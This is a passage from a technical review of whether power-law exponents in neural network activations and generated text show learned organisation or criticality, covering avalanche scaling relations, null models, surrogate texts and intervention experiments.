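These experiments support claims about texts produced under particular settings, such as that a model's articles are more repetitive or less surprising than human ones. They are much weaker evidence about the model's hidden states, because very different hidden states can produce identical text.

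We can change the eigenvalue exponent α of the vectors entering a model's output layer without changing any exponent computed from its text. Multiplying the vectors by a suitable invertible matrix gives them equal variance in every direction, which makes α 0. If we also multiply the layer's weights by the inverse, the two changes cancel, so every token keeps its probability and the model writes the same text.

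The embeddings in the temperature experiments don't solve the problem, because they are fixed vectors that encode the text and not what the model computed in context. Researchers could test whether text exponents are related to hidden-state exponents by computing both for many models. The text exponents would come from text that each model generates at comparable settings, and the hidden-state exponents from activations recorded while every model processes the same human text. Differences in the input text then couldn't explain a correlation between the two exponents across models.

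## Does a power law show learned organisation?

A power law in a model's activity or output is evidence of learned organisation only if a suitable comparison, such as the same network before training, gives a different result. Many studies of spectral exponents conclude from a power law that the model must be near a critical point or organised like a brain, because physical systems near a critical point produce power laws. But systems far from a critical point also produce them, and a network can be at a critical point before it has learned anything.

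### The argument from criticality

A critical point is a boundary between two kinds of behaviour. Below a certain temperature, the atoms in a magnet tend to line up however far apart they are. Above it, only nearby atoms line up, and the correlation between atoms falls exponentially with distance. At the critical temperature, the correlation falls as a power law.

Neuroscientists look for a similar boundary in avalanches, which are bursts of activity that spread from neuron to neuron and die out. If each active neuron activates m others on average, the average avalanche contains 1/(1 − m) neurons, which is 2 for m = 0.5, 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. At m = 1 the average is infinite, and the probability of an avalanche of size S falls as S^(-3/2). Recordings from several species show roughly power-law avalanches. According to the critical brain hypothesis, brains stay near this boundary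 because a network there can respond to both weak and strong inputs and pass signals a long way without runaway activity.

Some AI safety researchers extend the hypothesis to language models. They note that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and that a single prompt or a little fine-tuning can sharply change a model's behaviour, as a small push can change a system at a critical point. These similarities are suggestive, but they aren't measurements of criticality.

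Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, measured how close 80 image-recognition networks were to criticality, the point at which a tiny change in the input neither grows nor shrinks. For each network, they took the logarithm of the largest factor by which it magnifies such a change and divided it by the network's depth, so a result of zero would mean criticality. Every network magnified changes, but the more accurate ones had results closer to zero. Measures of criticality explained 32% to 50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7% to 20% for measures of network size.

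This evidence doesn't depend on fitting a power law. But all 80 networks were on the same side of the critical point, so the comparison can't show whether accuracy peaks at that point or simply improves as networks become less sensitive.

### Why several exponents are better than one

A single slope can take almost any value without contradicting the claim of criticality. The theory of avalanches makes a more demanding prediction, which involves three slopes. Suppose the probability of an avalanche of size S falls as S^(-a), the probability of one lasting for a time D falls as D^(-b), and the average size grows with duration as D^c. The share of avalanches larger than S then falls as S^(-(a−1)), and the share longer than D falls as D^(-(b−1)). If the longest avalanches are also the largest, those longer than D are the ones larger than about D^c. The two shares must therefore match, which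 requires

c = (b − 1) / (a − 1)

For example, a = 1.5 and b = 2 give c = 2. The theory also predicts shape collapse, meaning that avalanches of different durations have the same average profile after rescaling.

Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, tested both predictions in networks with 3,000 layers and random weights. They tracked a signal's strength from layer to layer and counted an avalanche as over when the strength fell below its starting level. The avalanche's size was the total excess over that level. About four million avalanches in the widest networks gave a predicted c of 1.59 and a measured c of 1.53, and the avalanche shapes collapsed well.

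The researchers chose the scale of the weights that made the size and duration plots straightest, so the straightness of those plots is weak evidence. The agreement between the three exponents is better evidence, because the researchers did not choose the scale to produce it.

But a random walk would produce similar exponents. Each layer of a random network multiplies the signal strength by a random factor. At the critical weight scale, these factors leave the strength roughly unchanged on average, so it rises and falls at random. For a random walk without drift, the time before the first return to the starting level follows a power law with exponent 3/2, and the area under the path up to that return follows one with exponent 4/3. The area grows as duration to the power 3/2. The networks' exponents, extrapolated to infinite width, were 1.53 for duration and 1.34 for size. Such a network can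 fairly be called critical, but the researchers made it so by setting the weight scale.

All these networks were untrained, as were the image networks that Ghavasieh and colleagues also analysed. In separate experiments, networks learned to classify images best when they started near the region where they were most sensitive to the weight scale. Criticality therefore seems to describe a good starting point for training rather than something a network learns. Ghavasieh and colleagues expect training to move networks away from criticality.

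Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, simulated a network of spiking neurons far from any transition. Its avalanche sizes and durations passed a standard test for power laws, and the avalanche shapes collapsed onto a single curve, but the exponents did not satisfy the relation expected at a transition.

But Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2023), in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, found a system that passes even this test. They simulated 1,024 neurons with no connections between them, all driven by the same five slowly changing inputs. The exponents agreed over a wide range of settings, without tuning to a critical point.

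| System | c predicted from the other exponents | c measured | Near a critical point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained deep networks | 1.59 | 1.53 | Yes |
| Spiking network | 2.64 | 1.50 | No |
| Unconnected neurons with shared inputs | 1.24 | 1.24 | No |

Language models could have the same problem as the unconnected neurons. All the dimensions of a hidden state respond to the same text, and a text's topic and style change slowly, so agreement between exponents could come from the text rather than from learned organisation.

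### Avalanches in a trained network

Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs with 8 to 128 hidden units to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then looked for avalanches in their activity. They counted a unit as active when its value was unusually far from its average, and defined an avalanche as a run of tokens that each had at least one active unit.

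In the smallest networks, the distribution of avalanche sizes fell off exponentially early in training, but after training it followed a power law up to a cut-off. The estimated m also rose during training, to about 0.9. These changes are better evidence of something learned than avalanches in an untrained network. But the exponent changed considerably with the threshold for counting a unit as active.

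The larger networks did not follow a power law and had a lower m, although most networks reached about 87% accuracy. The task therefore did not require a network to be near a critical point.

Comparing avalanches between networks of different sizes is also questionable. If the units were independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations would leave all 8 units of a small network inactive at about 32% of tokens, but all 128 units of a large one inactive at only about one token in 100 million. The large network's avalanches would therefore almost never end. Real units are correlated, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it. The estimates of m are more convincing, because they gave the same ordering without a threshold.

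Ren and Feng also found long-range correlations in activity, with β near 0.8 in the smallest networks. Correlations in a single process with m below 1 would decay exponentially, so Ren and Feng suggest that each review has its own m and that averaging over many reviews produces the power law. If so, long-range correlations can appear even when none of the individual processes is critical.

### Other sources of power laws

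A sum of processes with different timescales can also look like a power law within a single text. Suppose a series has four independent components whose correlations fade exponentially over 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, perhaps reflecting phrases, sentences, paragraphs and topics, and which make up 69%, 22%, 7% and 2% of the variance. The correlation of the whole series is 0.54 at a distance of one token, 0.16 at ten and 0.044 at 100. It falls by a factor of about 3.3 and then about 3.7, which is not far from a power law with an exponent of 0.5, where the correlation falls by a factor of 3.2 with each tenfold increase in distance.

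Word frequencies can follow a power law with even less structure. Suppose a monkey presses 26 letter keys and a space bar at random. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times less likely but multiplies the number of possible words by 26. A word's probability therefore falls as a power of its rank, with an exponent of log 27 / log 26, or about 1.01, which is close to the value for real languages. Touboul and Destexhe list this among several mechanisms that produce power laws without a critical point. The survey *Complex Systems* (2011) concludes that no single theory is likely to explain all power laws.

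Hierarchy is another source of power laws. In Kühn and Rosenow's artificial languages, correlations followed a power law at every temperature tested. Near an ordinary critical point, we would expect correlations to level off on one side and fall exponentially on the other, but neither happened. Evidence for a critical point should therefore include measurements on both sides of it.

### Long-range correlation in meaningless text

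*Fractal Illusions* tested whether long-range correlations in sentence length require meaningful writing. Chinese university students produced texts in several ways, and the researchers measured each sentence by its number of characters:

| Text | H | β | H after a computer shuffled the sentence lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novel *Fan Hua*, as published | 0.65 | 0.35 | Not given |
| The novel with punctuation inserted at random by 20 students | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
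| The same, with the novel's characters scrambled first | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Random typing by 100 students | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Sentences picked from different books by 150 students | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The researchers estimated H with a version of DFA, fitting windows from about 9 sentences to 1,000 sentences or a fifth of the text, whichever was shorter. They fitted β where log f was below −2.75 but didn't give the base of the logarithm. For the 6,061 sentences picked from books, this range contains about 11 frequencies if the base is 10 and about 390 if it is e. The two exponents also disagree for the typed text, where an H of 0.54 would imply a β of 0.08.

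Three of the four meaningless texts had a higher H than the novel, so a high H doesn't show that a text makes sense. But calling the students' method "random" is misleading, because sentence lengths in random order would have an H of about 0.5, as they did after the computer shuffled them.

Differences between students could explain much of the correlation. If one student adds a full stop every few characters and the next does so rarely, joining their sections produces a long run of short sentences followed by a long run of long ones. This explanation works less well for the sentences picked from books, since each student contributed only about 40 sentences. The same problem could arise in a language model study that joins texts from different sources into one series.

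### Which null model answers which question

A null model lacks the property of interest but keeps simpler ones. The right choice depends on the claim:

| Question | Comparison | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model learn the exponent? | The same network before training | Training changes α in image and language models. There seem to be no results for β or H in transformers. |
| Does token order matter? | The same tokens, shuffled | Shuffling hidden states removes their long-range pattern. There seem to be no before-and-after results for α with shuffled input text. |
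| Does meaning matter? | Surrogate text with the same word frequencies and H | Surrogates reproduce the H of real books. There seem to be no results for hidden states. |
| Does the exponent only reflect the decoding setting? | Outputs with the same average entropy | There seem to be no results. |

Paquette and colleagues give the clearest results on untrained networks, using networks that classify small photographs. The power law was present before training, but training changed its slope. The photographs had an α of 1.35. In untrained networks, α ranged from 1.05 to 1.39 across the layers of a convolutional network and from 1.13 to 1.34 in a ResNet. After training, α in the middle layers was as low as 0.56 in the convolutional network and 0.33 in the ResNet, and it rose in the last layer.

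*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fitted power laws to language models' activation spectra both before and after training. In the checkpoints that Li's group studied, α rises and falls as training proceeds. These results also suggest looking for learning in the value of α rather than in the existence of a power law.

The result for an untrained network can depend heavily on how researchers choose its random weights. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 8 trained language models with 156 untrained versions, which they made by replacing the weights inside the layers with random numbers. For each document, they measured the participation ratio of the hidden states and how far the mean hidden state was from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document.

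In most untrained networks with small random weights, activations became concentrated in a few directions as depth increased. In most with large random weights, activations spread across many directions and documents became hard to tell apart. The trained models all ended up in a small region between these extremes, with a participation ratio of about 117. Some untrained networks passed through that region, so anyone measuring only one layer could have mistaken them for trained ones. Song and colleagues didn't fit an exponent, but α measured at a single layer could mislead in the same way. The fairest baseline is the same model with its starting weights, if its developers have published them.

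**Shuffled tokens.** α doesn't depend on the order of the hidden states, so a shuffling test has to shuffle the input text. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) shuffled 1,024-token prompts for Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and averaged over 20 random orders of each prompt. It measured intrinsic dimension, but the same design would work for α.

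The size of the shuffled units also matters. Shuffling words destroys both grammar and topic, while shuffling whole sentences preserves the grammar within each one. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* cites earlier findings that shuffling sentences still lowers H substantially, so some of the long-range dependence comes from sentence order.

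The same paper introduces a way to generate surrogate text, which has no meaning but keeps the original text's word frequencies and H. The method starts with artificial noise that has long-range correlations and one value for each word in the original text. The lowest values become the most frequent word, the next lowest become the second most frequent word, and so on.

For example, suppose a text contains "the" three times, "rain" twice and "fell" once, and the noise is 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, −0.2, −1.1, −0.6. The three lowest values become "the", the next two become "rain" and the highest becomes "fell", so the surrogate is "rain rain fell the the the". Slow swings in the noise become slow swings between common and rare words. The conversion weakens the correlations a little, so the method adjusts the noise until the surrogate has the same H as the original.

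Surrogates of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Newton's *Principia* matched the originals' word counts exactly and their H closely, so the H of a series of word ranks can't show that a text has meaning. Similarly, if a language model's hidden states gave the same β for a surrogate as for the original, that β wouldn't show that the model had processed meaning. A different β would be harder to interpret, because the surrogate lacks grammar as well as meaning. Comparing the surrogate with sentence-shuffled text would help to separate the effects of the two.

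Two models can produce text with different exponents only because one samples more randomly. To test for this, researchers could adjust each model's temperature until both have the same average entropy (uncertainty about the next token), say 2 bits per token, and then compare exponents. The GPT-2 study by Ugail and Howard needed this control.

Matching average entropy wouldn't remove every difference, because a text that alternates between repetition and gibberish can have the same average as ordinary prose. For hidden states, it is simpler to give every model the same text.

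### What an intervention would add

Even if an exponent passes all these comparisons, it may correlate with better model behaviour without causing it. Researchers can test this by deliberately changing the exponent, but only if the intervention changes little else.

Vock and Meisel (2025) trained digit-recognition networks with a penalty for being far from the critical point. Accuracy rose with all four methods of initialising the weights, and it was highest when the penalty targeted the critical point rather than a value on either side.

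A year later, the same two researchers kept similar networks near the critical point by another method, and accuracy fell (Vock and Meisel, 2026, *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*). Their rule strengthened the inputs of neurons whose output varied little between images and weakened the inputs of those whose output varied a lot. Ordinary training moved the networks away from the critical point and gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy was lower the more strongly the rule opposed this drift.

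The results probably differ because the methods changed the weights in different ways. The penalty was part of the training objective, so training could adjust the weights to suit both the penalty and the task. The rule did not depend on the task and often moved the weights in a different direction from training. Neither result therefore shows the effect of criticality alone.

Changing α in a language model would raise the same problem. In a layer with 1,000 directions and an α of 1.2, multiplying the hidden state's component along direction j by j^0.1 would lower α to 1.0, and the largest factor would be about 2. If the model's predictions then got worse, the cause could be the new slope or the rescaling itself, which later layers had not learned to handle.

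As a control, researchers could assign the same 1,000 factors to the directions at random, which would leave the overall slope almost unchanged. If this did as much damage as changing the slope, the slope would probably not be the cause. They could also continue training the model after each change to see whether it recovers and whether α returns to its old value. There seem to be no published experiments of this kind on language models. The closest are experiments on image networks by Nassar's group and by He and Ozay, which changed the spectrum but did not test an equally large change that left the exponent the same.
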